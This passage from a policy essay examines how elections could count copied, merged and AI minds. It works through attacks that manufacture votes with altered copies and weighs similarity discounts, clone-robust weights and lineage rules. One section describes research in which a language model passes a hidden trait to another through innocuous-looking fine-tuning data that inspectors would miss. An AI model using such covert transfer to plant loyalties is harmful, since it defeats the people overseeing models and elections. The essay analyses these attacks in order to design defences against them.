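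If a dead copy's share passes to the surviving copies instead, the total stays constant, but each copy gains from the deaths of the others. In a group of 1,001, one death raises each survivor's vote only from 1/1,001 to 1/1,000, but in a group of two, it doubles the survivor's vote. Killing a human opponent takes one vote from the other side and adds none to the killer's. If Beth deletes Ann, Ann's side loses half a vote and Beth's gains half, so the margin changes by twice Ann's weight.

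Many legal systems prevent murderers from inheriting from their victims, and election law could similarly bar a copy from inheriting a sibling's share of the vote if she caused that sibling's deletion. This rule would be hard to enforce where one mind pays for the hardware that the others run on, since she could stop paying shortly before an election.

It may also be unclear whether a copy has died. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that someone could easily "resurrect" a digital person from a saved copy. If every saved copy held a share, a voter who made nightly backups would lose nearly all her voting weight within a year. A better rule would give shares only to running minds and require anyone who restores a saved copy to divide the weight again. Officials would then need to know which minds were running on the day they closed the roll.

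Merging raises the opposite problem. To keep weight proportional to entitlement, a merged mind must have the combined weight of the minds that formed it. This is harmless when copies of one voter merge, because their shares can never add up to more than the original vote. But if two unrelated citizens merge, the merged mind has two votes, and a rich mind could collect hundreds by paying poorer ones to join it.

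Absorbing other members is also a good strategy in small bodies. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) reports that a member never lowers her Shapley-Shubik index by taking over another's weight. A council member who could absorb her fellow copies would therefore have a reason to do so, whether or not they wanted to merge.

A limit of one vote per mind would stop voters from accumulating votes by merging. Copies of the same voter could still reunite without loss, while unrelated citizens who merged would lose whatever they had above one vote. The limit departs from strict proportionality, but nobody could use it to gain votes, because merging would never increase the total.

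### Copying the other side's voters

Vote division removes the benefit of copying one's own supporters, but it creates a reason to copy one's opponents. Suppose an attacker who favors the minority steals the stored states of 223 digital voters in the majority, makes nine copies of each, and alters the copies to support the minority. If officials divide each victim's vote equally among the ten minds, the victim keeps a tenth of the vote and the altered copies get nine tenths. This moves 223 × 0.9 = 200.7 votes to the minority, which wins by 5,000.7 to 4,999.3.

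She could also make fewer copies of more people, as the following table shows.

| Altered copies of each victim | Victims needed | Copies in total | Cost at ten cents a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401 | 401 | $40.10 |
| 2 | 301 | 602 | $60.20 |
| 9 | 223 | 2,007 | $200.70 |
| 201 | 201 | 40,401 | $4,040.10 |

The attack in the table that needs the fewest copies takes 401, exactly as many as the minority would need without any rule. This count leaves out the work of stealing and altering minds, which would probably be far greater than the work of copying them. An attacker who found minds hard to steal would make more copies of each, but she would still need at least 201 victims, since each has only one vote to lose. A joint ballot makes the attack easier. Two altered copies can outvote their original and take her whole vote, so 201 victims and 402 copies would be enough.

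*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that governments could ban attempts to simulate a living person without their consent. They would still need a rule for counting copies made despite the ban. If each stolen copy received its own vote, voters could manufacture supporters by leaving their stored states unprotected and reporting a theft.

Shulman and Bostrom's wording suggests a better answer, which is to take the shares from the *creator* of the duplicates. The creator is also the original when a mind copies itself, but not when a thief copies someone else, and then the shares should come from the thief's vote. She and her 401 stolen copies would share one vote, the victims would keep theirs, and the majority would still win by 5,200 to 4,800. A commenter under Armstrong's post proposed a harsher version, in which an illegal clone takes over all the legal rights of whoever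 made it, including property and titles.

Making the creator share a vote with the copies fails if the creator, such as a firm or a foreign government, has no vote. Officials could then give the copies no weight, which would protect the election but leave 401 people without a vote because of a crime they did not commit. Officials would also have to identify the thief, or at least know which mind was the victim, but an altered copy might sincerely remember being the victim.

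A voter could sell her consent to being copied. Under vote division, a citizen with no interest in politics could let a buyer make nine altered copies of her and so control nine tenths of her vote. The secret ballot would not prevent this, because the buyer could inspect the copies' political opinions before paying. He would have much better evidence of how they would vote than any bribe provides today. Letting the original set the shares would not prevent the sale either, since she could agree to assign most of her vote to the altered copies. The law would have to forbid copying in exchange for payment, or deny weight to copies whose views someone had deliberately changed, though officials may struggle to detect such changes.

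### Counts that still use heads

Dividing one vote among copies changes the weight of each ballot but not how people are counted for other purposes. Suppose a law allows 500 voters to force a referendum by signing a petition. A digital mind and 499 of her copies could do so by themselves, even though they would share only one vote in the referendum. Limits on political donations have the same weakness. If each donor may give $1,000, a mind and her 1,000 copies may together give $1,001,000.

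A fairly simple solution to these cases is to apply the voting shares to signatures and donations as well. The 500 signatures would then count as less than one signature if the other copies did not sign, and the group would share a single $1,000 donation limit. Petition organizers would need access to the weights on the electoral roll, with some protection for the signers' privacy.

Schwitzgebel's census problem is more difficult. Suppose the 10,000 voters live in two equal districts that share 20 seats in proportion to population. If a mind in one district makes 1,000 copies who live there, that district has 6,000 of the 11,000 residents. Its share of the seats rises from 10 to about 10.9, or 11 after rounding, even though its voters' combined voting weight has not changed. A census could assign seats by voting weight, but it would still have to count every copy to plan services for them.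 In the United States, assigning seats by voting weight might also require a constitutional amendment, since the Fourteenth Amendment bases each state's representation on "the whole number of persons" in it.

Welfare payments are the hardest to divide because, unlike votes, copies may need them to survive. Unlimited copying would make an equal basic income unaffordable. Shulman and Bostrom point out that adjusting payments so that everyone benefited equally would direct most of the money to minds that are cheap to run, because a sum that keeps a human alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year. The state could instead make a mind and its copies share one payment, which would protect the budget as vote division protects an election. But as a commenter under Armstrong's post observed, someone who made 100 clones might leave each of them with too little to live on.

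## Small variations between copies and discounts for similarity

Officials can divide a vote among copies only if they recognize them as copies. Suppose the election office shares one vote among a mind and its copies but gives every new mind its own vote. An attacker can get around this rule by altering her copies until they pass as new minds. If 401 of them pass, the minority of 4,800 wins, just as it would without the rule. Her only extra expense is altering the copies.

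The office could not limit the rule to exact duplicates, because two copies stop being identical as soon as they have different experiences. It would have to decide how different a copy must be to count as a new mind.

### Changing everything except the vote

A commenter under Armstrong's 2013 post thought that a required percentage of divergence would be "too easy to hack." Another forum discussion describes how a movement that wants to multiply could get around such a rule. It would work out which traits its goals depend on, keep those, and change the rest at random, for example by giving each copy a new favorite color.

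Suppose officials compare minds on 1,000 yes-or-no traits and treat two minds as copies if they differ on fewer than 300. An attacker whose vote depends on 20 of these traits could keep those 20 and set the other 980 by coin toss in each copy. Any two copies would then differ on about 490 traits. Two strangers whose traits were all independent would differ on about 500, and chance typically shifts that figure by about 16 either way, so no threshold could reliably separate copies from strangers. Real strangers often share a language, schooling and popular culture, so they might even look more alike than the copies do.

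Altering a mind is risky for the attacker because memories and values are connected, and a random change might turn a copy against her cause. But she can tolerate some mistakes if she makes more copies than she needs.

Once the copies have been thoroughly varied in superficial ways, they resemble one another only in the ways that political allies do. If officials looked for groups of voters who agree on the same 20 traits, they could also flag honest members of the minority, who probably share most of those traits because the traits decide how someone votes.

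Officials could instead require copies to differ from the original on the traits that decide her vote. Another commenter under Armstrong's post objected that if a government dictates how new minds must differ from their parents so that they vote differently, it might as well abolish voting and set policy itself.

The forum discussion that describes the attack also suggests a more flexible rule, which weights voters by compressibility. A compression program shortens data by storing repeated material once, so a file that describes 1,000 identical minds is hardly longer than a file that describes one. Officials could base each voter's weight on how much her description adds to a compressed record of the whole electorate. The rule is also meant to prevent a race to the bottom, in which movements simplify the minds they copy so they can run more of them with the same computing power.

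Unfortunately, a compression program cannot shorten random data. In the example, each altered copy adds about 980 bits to the record, one for each random trait, while a stranger with 1,000 independent traits adds 1,000. The copy therefore gets 98 percent of a stranger's weight. An honest voter whose tastes resemble her neighbors' might get less weight than the copy.

According to the same discussion, the attack works less well for a movement with complicated views, because its members must have more in common. If its program depends on 500 of the 1,000 traits, each copy adds only about 500 bits and gets half a stranger's voting weight. A compressibility rule would therefore favor single-issue campaigns over parties with long platforms.

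### Counting a crowd by its effective number

Statisticians have a simpler way to discount similar voters. Suppose *n* voters each give an opinion as a number, the opinions all have variance *s*², and the average correlation between two voters is *r*. (Correlation is 0 if the opinions are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.) The variance of the average opinion is then *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With *m* independent voters it would be *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters who would provide as much information as the actual group:

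*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the group's effective number. It approaches 1/*r* as the group grows and never exceeds it, as the following table shows.

| Average correlation *r* | Effective number of 1,000 voters | Effective number of 1,000,000 voters | Upper limit, 1/*r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |

If officials could apply this discount to the attacker and her copies alone, it would work better than a threshold. The group would need an effective number above 401, which it could never reach if *r* were 0.0025 or more. The copies in the example share 20 of 1,000 traits and match on the others only by chance. Their correlation across all the traits is therefore 0.02, and even a million of them would count as fewer than 50 voters.

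The attacker could respond by giving officials more irrelevant traits to compare. If she added 9,000 random tastes and memories to each copy and the office took them into account, *r* would fall to 0.002. She could then win with 2,021 copies, which would cost $202.10 at ten cents each.

Officials who knew which voters were copies could split one vote among them. They would need a similarity discount only if they did not know, and they would then have to apply it to everyone. Suppose the minority consists of 4,800 like-minded humans with an average correlation of 0.05. Their effective number is 4,800/240.95, or about 20. If the 5,200 members of the majority are equally alike, they also count as about 20, and their lead shrinks from 400 votes to about a hundredth of a vote. If the majority's correlation is 0.06 instead, its effective number is only 16.6 and the majority loses.

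The larger side can therefore lose because its members have more in common. A correlation of 0.05 is not especially high. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If voters' opinions were that correlated, no group, however large, would count as more than ten voters.

Applying the formula to each side also creates a new attack. Suppose the average correlation within each side is 0.05 and someone makes 1,000 exact copies of one majority voter. The majority grows to 6,200 voters, but its average correlation rises to about 0.075 and its effective number falls from 19.9 to 13.4. The minority then wins, although the attacker has not changed anyone's opinions or disguised the copies.

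The formula is better suited to panels of judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 language model configurations to check product labels. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel supplied only about 2.6 independent judgments. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and still 0.34 between judges from different families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an upper limit of about 2.6 independent judgments, and the first five judges were enough to reach 90 percent of it. *RoPoLL* (2026) found higher correlations among 13 judges, from 0.49 to 0.71 depending on the data. At those levels, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.4 to 2 independent ones.

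A panel of this kind is trying to find the correct answer, so a judge who repeats the others' mistakes contributes little. An election must also account for what each person stands to gain or lose. If a new dam would flood 4,800 homes, the owners' opinions about it will be highly correlated, but each owner would still lose a home.

### Weights that extra copies cannot inflate

In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) look for a discount with fewer side effects. They focus mainly on benchmarks for AI models, where ten nearly identical tasks would give one skill too much importance. They place the tasks in a space where distance represents dissimilarity and give each task a share of the total weight. The same method could assign weights to voters.

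The weighting rule must meet five conditions. Every voter must have some weight, and voters in symmetrical positions must have equal weight. Near-copies must have nearly equal weights. If voters move slightly, their weights must change only slightly. Finally, adding a near-copy must have almost no effect on voters beyond a chosen distance from it.

The final condition, locality, prevents the attack on the majority that uses exact copies of one of its members. Weights always add up to 1, so if distant voters keep their weights, the copied voter's neighborhood must keep its total too. The copies may still take weight from her honest neighbors.

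Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that a stricter rule, under which a voter and her near-copies together keep almost exactly the weight she had alone, conflicts with treating near-copies alike. If there are one outsider and three near-copies, the near-copies should share half the weight. If the three are equally different from one another, symmetry gives each a sixth. But if two of them are much more alike than the third, those two count almost as one mind, so they get an eighth each and the third gets a quarter. Either arrangement is possible however similar the three become, so practically identical minds could have very different weights.

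To meet their five conditions, Berriaud and Wattenhofer treat every point in the space as an imaginary elector with one unit of support. Each elector divides its unit equally among the real voters within a fixed radius. Suppose the space is a line, the radius is 1, Ann is at 0, and Carl is at 10. Each receives support from a stretch of length 2, so each has half the total weight.

Now Ann makes a copy of herself at 0.1. The two of them draw support from the stretch between −1 and 1.1, which is 2.1 long, while Carl still has his stretch of 2. Together they have 2.1/4.1 of the weight, or 51.2 percent, instead of the two thirds they would have with equal votes. If Ann placed 1,000 copies between 0 and 0.1, the group would still have 51.2 percent.

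This construction needs ordinary geometric space, but Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extend the approach to any measure of distance. They choose a distance and link every pair of elements closer than that. They divide the weight equally among groups of elements with exactly the same links, then equally within each group. Finally, they average the resulting weights over all distances up to a limit, α. Their main example is a news feed that an attacker floods with variations on one message. In a small simulation with 26 posts, 20 added variants took up close to half the feed when all posts had equal weight. Under the new rule, the campaign had about as much weight as a few independent posts.

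Berriaud and colleagues prove a limit on the attacker's share that depends on how widely she spreads her variants, not on how many she makes. For an election, however, the proof alone offers very little protection. If there are *n* original voters and every copy lies within a distance ρ of the original, the attacker can get the weight of everyone in the neighborhood plus up to 2*n*²ρ/α. With 10,000 voters, the extra term is 200 million times ρ/α. To keep it below one percent of the total weight, ρ would have to be less than a twenty-billionth of α. This is a worst case, and in the simulations the campaign's share leveled off at roughly a multiple of ρ/α.

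The simulated feed also contained six similar posts from independent users, and the rule reduced their weight too. Berriaud and colleagues accept this as unavoidable. If the distance measure cannot distinguish coordinated from genuine agreement, a defense against repetition must affect both.

A related method deals with duplicate options instead of duplicate voters. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies how developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a program learns a score for each answer from their choices. Procaccia and colleagues want the scores to be robust to near-copies. For any tolerance, however small, adding a new answer close enough to an existing one must not change any score by more than that tolerance.

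The standard training method does not meet this condition. A modified version fixes this by weighting each answer according to the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In a test of both methods on descriptions of Paris, a language model simulated people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, romance scored highest before near-copies were added, and art scored highest afterwards. Under the weighted method, the scores hardly changed.

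Weighting voters this way would be dangerous, as an example from Procaccia and colleagues shows. Three answers occupy corners of a square, and the one at the top right has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy a tenth of the way along the top edge raises the pair's total weight only to 0.42, but the newcomer gets 0.395 and the original keeps just 0.025. An attacker could take weight from an opponent in the same way, by making a slightly altered copy that stood between the opponent and most of the space. Berriaud and Wattenhofer criticize the method because close neighbors can end up with entirely different weights.

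The proof by Procaccia and colleagues also assumes that people give similar answers similar values. The equivalent assumption for an election, that similar minds vote similarly, is plausible. But minds that differ in many ways can also vote the same way, which is why superficial variation between copies can work. The proof's guarantee doesn't cover copies that vary enough for officials to stop treating them as near-copies.

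### Choosing the measure of distance

Berriaud and Wattenhofer assume that whoever uses their method already has a suitable measure of distance. In an election, choosing that measure would be a political fight. In the example of the line, two voters get full weight if they are at least 2 apart. If Ann made 401 copies and placed them at 20, 22, 24 and so on, each would have as much weight as Carl. She couldn't do this if position on the line represented opinions about taxes and her copies had to share her opinion. But if officials also counted musical taste, she could space the copies out by giving them different tastes in music.

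Every party would therefore try to influence which traits officials compared, because it could gain from the choice without manufacturing any voters. A party with rural supporters of many religions would want officials to compare religion, while a party popular with atheists in every region would prefer geography.

Publishing the measure would show attackers where to place their copies, but keeping it secret would let officials bias the result unnoticed. Berriaud and colleagues prefer a transparent measure that people have agreed on, and they acknowledge that attackers may then place copies just beyond α. They suggest setting α based on the distance at which a variant no longer reinforces the original message. This is reasonable for propaganda, since a post that differs too much from the original claim may no longer persuade anyone of it. It does not help with elections, because a ballot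 counts for the same side no matter how much the voter who cast it differs from the original.

### Duplicate accounts in online funding and voting

Online communities have years of experience with individuals who pose as many people. One target is quadratic funding, which *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) proposed to pay for projects that benefit many people. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and a central fund pays the difference between that amount and the donations. If 99 people give $100 each, the project receives (99 × 10)², or $980,100. If one person gives the same $9,900, the project receives only $9,900, so that person has a strong reason to pose as 99 people.

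The 2018 paper calls collusion and fraud the system's central vulnerabilities. It recommends checking identities, auditing small groups that attract large subsidies, and imposing penalties much larger than the sums stolen. Gitcoin, a platform that uses quadratic rules to fund projects, checks identities through a service called Passport. According to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024), users have to submit social media accounts and pay some tokens, which makes false accounts more expensive.

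A funder could also discount correlated donors, without deciding which of them are real, by paying a smaller subsidy for pairs who often support the same projects. The $980,100 consists of the $9,900 in donations plus a subsidy of $970,200, or $200 for each pair of donors. If the funder cut the subsidy by 90 percent for every pair in this group, the project would receive $106,920.

This discount has the same weaknesses as the others. The attacker could have each account make a few small donations to unrelated projects, so that no two accounts had similar histories. But neighbors who support the same school, library and park because they live nearby would lose most of their subsidy.

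Some online organizations give members voting power based on how many digital tokens they hold. Under quadratic voting, an account's power grows with the square root of its holdings, which is supposed to limit the influence of the rich. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) examined 50 proposals in five such organizations and calculated the cost of matching the voting power of all the honest participants. In Uniswap, the most expensive of the five, someone who spread her tokens across many accounts would need about $74,900 on average, 4,039 times less than with one vote per token. In the other four, quadratic voting was between 1,172 and 3,006 times cheaper to attack this way than one vote per token.

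Organizations catch some duplicate accounts. Many try to attract users with airdrops, giving free tokens to people who have used their software. Duplicates made up over 30 percent of the accounts in some notable airdrops, according to *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025). Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops*, traced accounts that had received tokens from the same source, and looked for similar activity and regular patterns of transfers among them. The 2025 paper adds the timing of important events in each account's history.

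Attackers can disguise such patterns. Berriaud and colleagues cite research on social media in which coordinated accounts deleted their activity to avoid detection and bots posted text that the best classifiers could not distinguish from human writing.

Duplicate accounts in airdrops can be detected partly because one person controls them all. She has to send them tokens and use each one, so they tend to act alike and their money has a common source. A copied mind, however, makes her own decisions and may earn her own money. Officials might find out who paid for her hardware in the week before an election, but her later behavior would show only that she resembled someone, as many unrelated voters do.

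### Unrelated minds that resemble each other

A similarity discount could also penalize digital minds that nobody copied. Current language models, whether or not they are minds, show how alike separately made systems can be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it looked at the questions both got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right.

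Kim and colleagues found that when two models in a set of 71 both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models agreed more often if they shared a company or an underlying design, but accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even after the researchers accounted for both factors.

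Resemblance between models can be misleading, as two pairs show. One of Meta's models for images and text seems to be based on one of its text-only models, and when both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 97 percent of the time. For a Google model and a model from another company, Writer, the figure was 99.87 percent, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. An official who looked only at agreement would suspect the second pair of being copies before the first. The second pair may have an undisclosed connection, but establishing that would require a test of descent.

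*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a similar pattern in forecasting. It compared predictions from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, the three models have an effective number of 1.2. If they were citizens, a discount based on the formula would give them little more than one vote between them, even though rival companies trained them separately.

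Different models also give similar answers when there is no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and measured the similarity of their answers on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. It would be hard to find a similarity threshold that showed whether two answers came from the same model.

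*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate how much models think alike, because answers to the same request share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. But Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell how much of it is peculiar to models without comparing their answers with human ones.

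An election office would need a similar baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes this point about multiple-choice tests, where raw agreement depends on which answers are available and how tempting they are. Two voters chosen at random agree about half the time in a vote that splits 52 to 48, but 82 percent of the time in one that splits 90 to 10, because one option is popular.

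Schaeffer and colleagues also found that they could reliably make the models' answers more varied by changing the instructions. If officials measured similarity through interviews or written answers, an attacker might only have to tell her copies to answer differently, without altering their stored states.

### Measuring similarity by votes cast

Officials could compare how people vote instead of relying on hobbies and interviews. Superficial variation by definition does not change a copy's vote, so it could not hide her from this test. But in a single election, everyone who votes the same way looks like a perfect copy. The correlation within each side is then 1, so each side has an effective number of 1, and the 5,200 tie with the 4,800. This result is much the same as Conitzer's coin toss, and for the same reason.

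A longer voting record would be more informative. Two people who decided 20 yes-or-no questions by coin toss would agree on all 20 only about once in a million times, whereas two copies who voted sincerely might do so often. But loyal members of the same party might too. A discount for similarity could also take much of the voting weight from a small religious community or a mining town because its members have the same interests. A copy made last week has no voting record, and officials could use the original's record instead only if they already knew whose copy she was.

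Older copies could evade the test by varying their votes superficially. If they cared about only one of the 20 questions, they could vote together on that one and toss coins on the others. Two copies would then agree on an average of 10.5 questions, compared with 10 for strangers who voted at random. Honest voters would have a reason to do the same. A party member who agreed with her party on everything could gain influence over the question she cared about most by voting against her own opinion on the rest. The results on those other questions would then be less meaningful.

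Comparing votes also threatens the secret ballot. To calculate how often two people agree, the office must link each voter's ballots across elections. Encrypted counting could hide those links, but voters who could see their own weights could still learn about other people's votes. Suppose a buyer pays someone to copy his unusual combination of answers to 20 questions. If she does, his own weight falls because another voter now closely matches him. If his weight doesn't fall, he knows she probably didn't vote as agreed.

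The office could keep the weights secret, but then a voter who had lost half her vote could neither find out nor appeal. Berriaud and colleagues think people deserve an explanation when a rule of this kind makes their posts less visible, and they define "sharing coefficients" that measure how much weight two elements share. A news feed user could learn from these which posts had made hers less visible, but a voter in an election that measured similarity by votes would learn which of her fellow citizens had voted as she did.

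## Tying voting weight to lineage

An attacker can change a copy's tastes, memories and opinions, but not where the copy came from. A lineage rule therefore makes all of a mind's descendants share its vote. The 401 altered copies that could pass as strangers in a similarity test would still descend from the attacker and share her vote, so the minority of 4,800 would gain no extra votes from them.

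Officials would have to know where each lineage begins and which minds belong to it, instead of deciding how different a copy must be to count as a new mind.

### One vote for each original human

Uploaded humans are the easiest case, because each started as a person with a birth record. In *3. Uploading*, a post in an online series on AI and ethics, Roger Dearnaley proposes counting only "the original biological individual." If the scan destroys someone's brain, the upload inherits her vote. If she survives, she, the upload and any later copies must share one vote. Dearnaley leaves open how they should divide it.

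He bases the rule on the human sense of fairness, which he thinks makes sense only among beings who care about the same things and can be counted. Uploads care about the same things because they have human desires, and the rule makes them countable. He opposes denying them a vote because they would be as upset as anyone else to become second-class citizens.

Tying voting weight to lineage makes manufacturing voters very slow, because the only way to start a new lineage is to raise a human child, whose politics nobody can guarantee.

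Dearnaley uses the word "upload" broadly enough to include uploads that do not reproduce every connection in a brain, such as a model that developers train on humans in general and then fine-tune (train further) on data about one person. If 3,000 citizens made uploads of themselves from the same general model, the uploads would have 3,000 human originals but one technical ancestor. An official who looked only at the software might treat them as one lineage with a single vote. The law would have to specify that a lineage starts with the person, not the general model. A model fine-tuned to resemble someone who never lived would then have no vote, even if it seemed human.

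### Copy clans as political units

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) predicts how a society of brain emulations, or "ems," would work. He calls all the copies of one original human a clan. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or even their identical twins, and he expects clans to act as units in politics, finance, legal liability and wage negotiations. Clans would also discourage their members from arguing or competing with one another. If he is right, a clan might find it fairly easy to cast one vote together.

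In his summary of the book's chapter on politics, Hanson says that "one em one vote works badly" but that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. He does not propose one vote per clan. He estimates that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, down to at least a millionth of human speed. A million ems at that speed would cost about as much to run as one at human speed, but they would have a million votes under equal voting and one vote between them under speed weighting. Speed weighting removes the gain from copying, but anyone who can afford faster hardware can still get more votes. Hanson adds that officials would have to monitor ems intrusively to know how fast they run.

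A lineage rule has the opposite weakness, because it ignores economic power. Hanson predicts that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Under Dearnaley's rule, these clans would have 1,000 votes between them, a millionth of the total in an electorate of a billion. With so much money and so few votes, they would have a strong reason to seek influence by lobbying or funding candidates.

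Hanson also assumes that people can usefully change an em only in limited ways, so members of a clan would stay fairly similar. A lineage rule for digital minds in general cannot rely on this, since someone may alter an AI until it has little in common with its ancestor.

### Voting weights in a family tree

Suppose two unrelated uploaded citizens, Dora and George, have one vote each. Dora makes an exact copy, Edith, and they split Dora's vote equally. Edith then makes Fay, an altered copy with very different political views, and gives Fay half of her share, so Edith and Fay each have a quarter of a vote. George still has one vote. Fay's views do not affect her share because voting weight follows descent.

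Fay and George have a child, Ira, a new mind that combines parts of both their stored states. If Ira received a new vote, any two digital minds could manufacture voters by having children, so his weight must come from his parents. Suppose each parent gives the child a third of their own weight. Two parents with full votes and their child would then have two thirds of a vote each. Fay has only a quarter of a vote, so she gives Ira 1/12 of a vote, while George, who has a full vote, gives him 1/3. Finally, Ira merges with Edith.

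| Event | Dora | Edith | Fay | George | Ira | Merged mind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | – | – | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| Dora makes an exact copy | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| Edith makes an altered copy | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| Fay and George have a child | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 5/12 | – | 2 |
| Edith and Ira merge | 1/2 | – | 1/6 | 2/3 | – | 2/3 | 2 |

The total stays at two votes throughout, as it must if copying is not to give anyone extra votes. But officials also need to know which founder each share came from. The merged mind has 1/3 of a vote from Dora (1/4 through Edith and 1/12 through Fay and Ira) and 1/3 from George. If George turned out never to have been a citizen, officials could cancel his 2/3 and half of the merged mind's weight without changing anyone else's.

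Under this rule, a parent loses voting weight with each descendant. A parent who gave up a third of her remaining weight for each of ten children would keep less than 2 percent of a vote. The split also depends on whether copies are made one after another or all at once. If Dora made 20 copies one after another and halved her weight each time, the first copy would have half a vote and Dora would have about a millionth. If she made all 20 at once, each of the 21 minds would have 1/21 of a vote.

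### Minds without a human original

An AI trained from scratch has no birth record and no founding vote to inherit. Dearnaley presents his rule as a solution for uploads and says that the situation for AIs is different. A legislature could give these AIs no votes, grant one new vote for each training run, or reserve a fixed share of all votes for them.

Giving no voting weight to AIs without human ancestry is the safest choice for the election. But Emma, the imagined AI with an ordinary adult's cognitive makeup, could never vote, while an uploaded human could keep her vote even after changing beyond recognition. Human ancestry would also become valuable, because an AI could pay a citizen to merge with it and the merged mind would keep the citizen's vote. The number of votes would not grow, but AIs that could afford it would gain some of them.

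If each training run earned a vote, the price of a vote would depend on the price of training. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) write in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* that training a large language model from scratch costs millions of dollars, while fine-tuning an existing model takes orders of magnitude less computation. At $1 million a run, the 401 votes the minority needs would cost $401 million instead of $40.10, and overturning a million-vote lead in a national election would cost $1 trillion.

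These prices would fall if training became cheaper. An attacker would also choose the smallest and cheapest model that qualified for a vote, so the law would need a minimum standard for the resulting mind. It would also have to define a training run carefully, because a firm could train one model for 99 percent of a run and then complete the last percent 401 times, producing 401 finished minds for the cost of about five full runs. A lineage rule should count these minds as one lineage, because they descend from the same unfinished model.

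A fixed share limits the damage in another way. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 votes belong to a block for AIs without human originals, and that 500 such AIs are evenly divided between the two sides. New AIs share the block with the existing ones. If an attacker adds *n* AIs to the minority's side, that side's part of the block is

500 × (250 + *n*)/(500 + *n*)

The attacker can overturn the majority's lead of 400 only by raising its share of the block from 250 votes to more than 450, which requires 2,001 new AIs. If the block had only 400 votes and 400 evenly divided AIs, no number of new AIs would be enough, because the attacker would need to take more than 200 votes from opponents who had only 200 in the block.

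The block therefore protects other voters when the lead is large compared with the block, but not in a very close election. It does little to protect the AIs already in it. In the first example, the attack would reduce each one's weight from one vote to a fifth of a vote. There is also no obvious way to choose the block's size. Tying it to the number of AIs would bring back the reward for creating more of them.

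### Imitating a mind instead of copying it

Once minds trained from scratch can earn votes, an attacker can create voters who share her politics but not her lineage. She could answer a very large number of questions, then train a network with random starting weights to give the same answers, a method called distillation. The new mind contains no part of her stored state, so it does not descend from her in the way that a copy does. It also doesn't have to resemble her closely, since it only has to agree with her about the vote to be useful in an election.

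If the legislature defined descent to include imitation, it would be hard to say where a lineage ends. A model that learned from the writing of millions of people would have millions of ancestors, and a student who adopted her teacher's opinions might count as the teacher's descendant. Excluding imitation would also cause problems. Some of the uploads Dearnaley describes are imitations built from data about a person, and citizens who uploaded themselves this way would expect to keep their votes.

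This loophole matters only if the law gives votes to AIs without human originals. Under Dearnaley's rule alone, an imitation either stands in for a particular citizen and shares her vote, or has no human original and no vote, so the attacker gains nothing. The more readily a society gives votes to AIs that are not uploads, the greater the risk from distillation.

A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that officials could fail to detect imitation even if they inspected the data that a new mind learned from. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers instructed one language model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, which contained no mention of the trait. The second model sometimes acquired the trait anyway and praised cats when asked about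 its favorite animal. If a political loyalty could pass between minds in this way, an inspector who read the training data would find no mention of it.

The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original model and trains small additions to its layers. If the effect does depend on LoRA, an attacker could use it only to alter an existing mind. Officials could still trace the altered mind to its base model because most of its weights would be unchanged. But they might never learn which mind had influenced its views.

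### Testing descent from answers

Nobody has tested descent between digital minds, but companies already want to know whether a rival has built on their models without permission. Researchers have developed provenance tests to detect this, and some require only the model's answers.

Nikolić and colleagues test whether one model derives from another by giving both the same random prompts and counting how often they produce the same next token, which is a word or part of a word. They then compare the suspected child with unrelated control models in the same way. If the suspected parent agrees with the child significantly more often than any control model does, they conclude that the child derives from it. They tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the relationships they reported were real, and they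 found 80 to 90 percent of the real ones.

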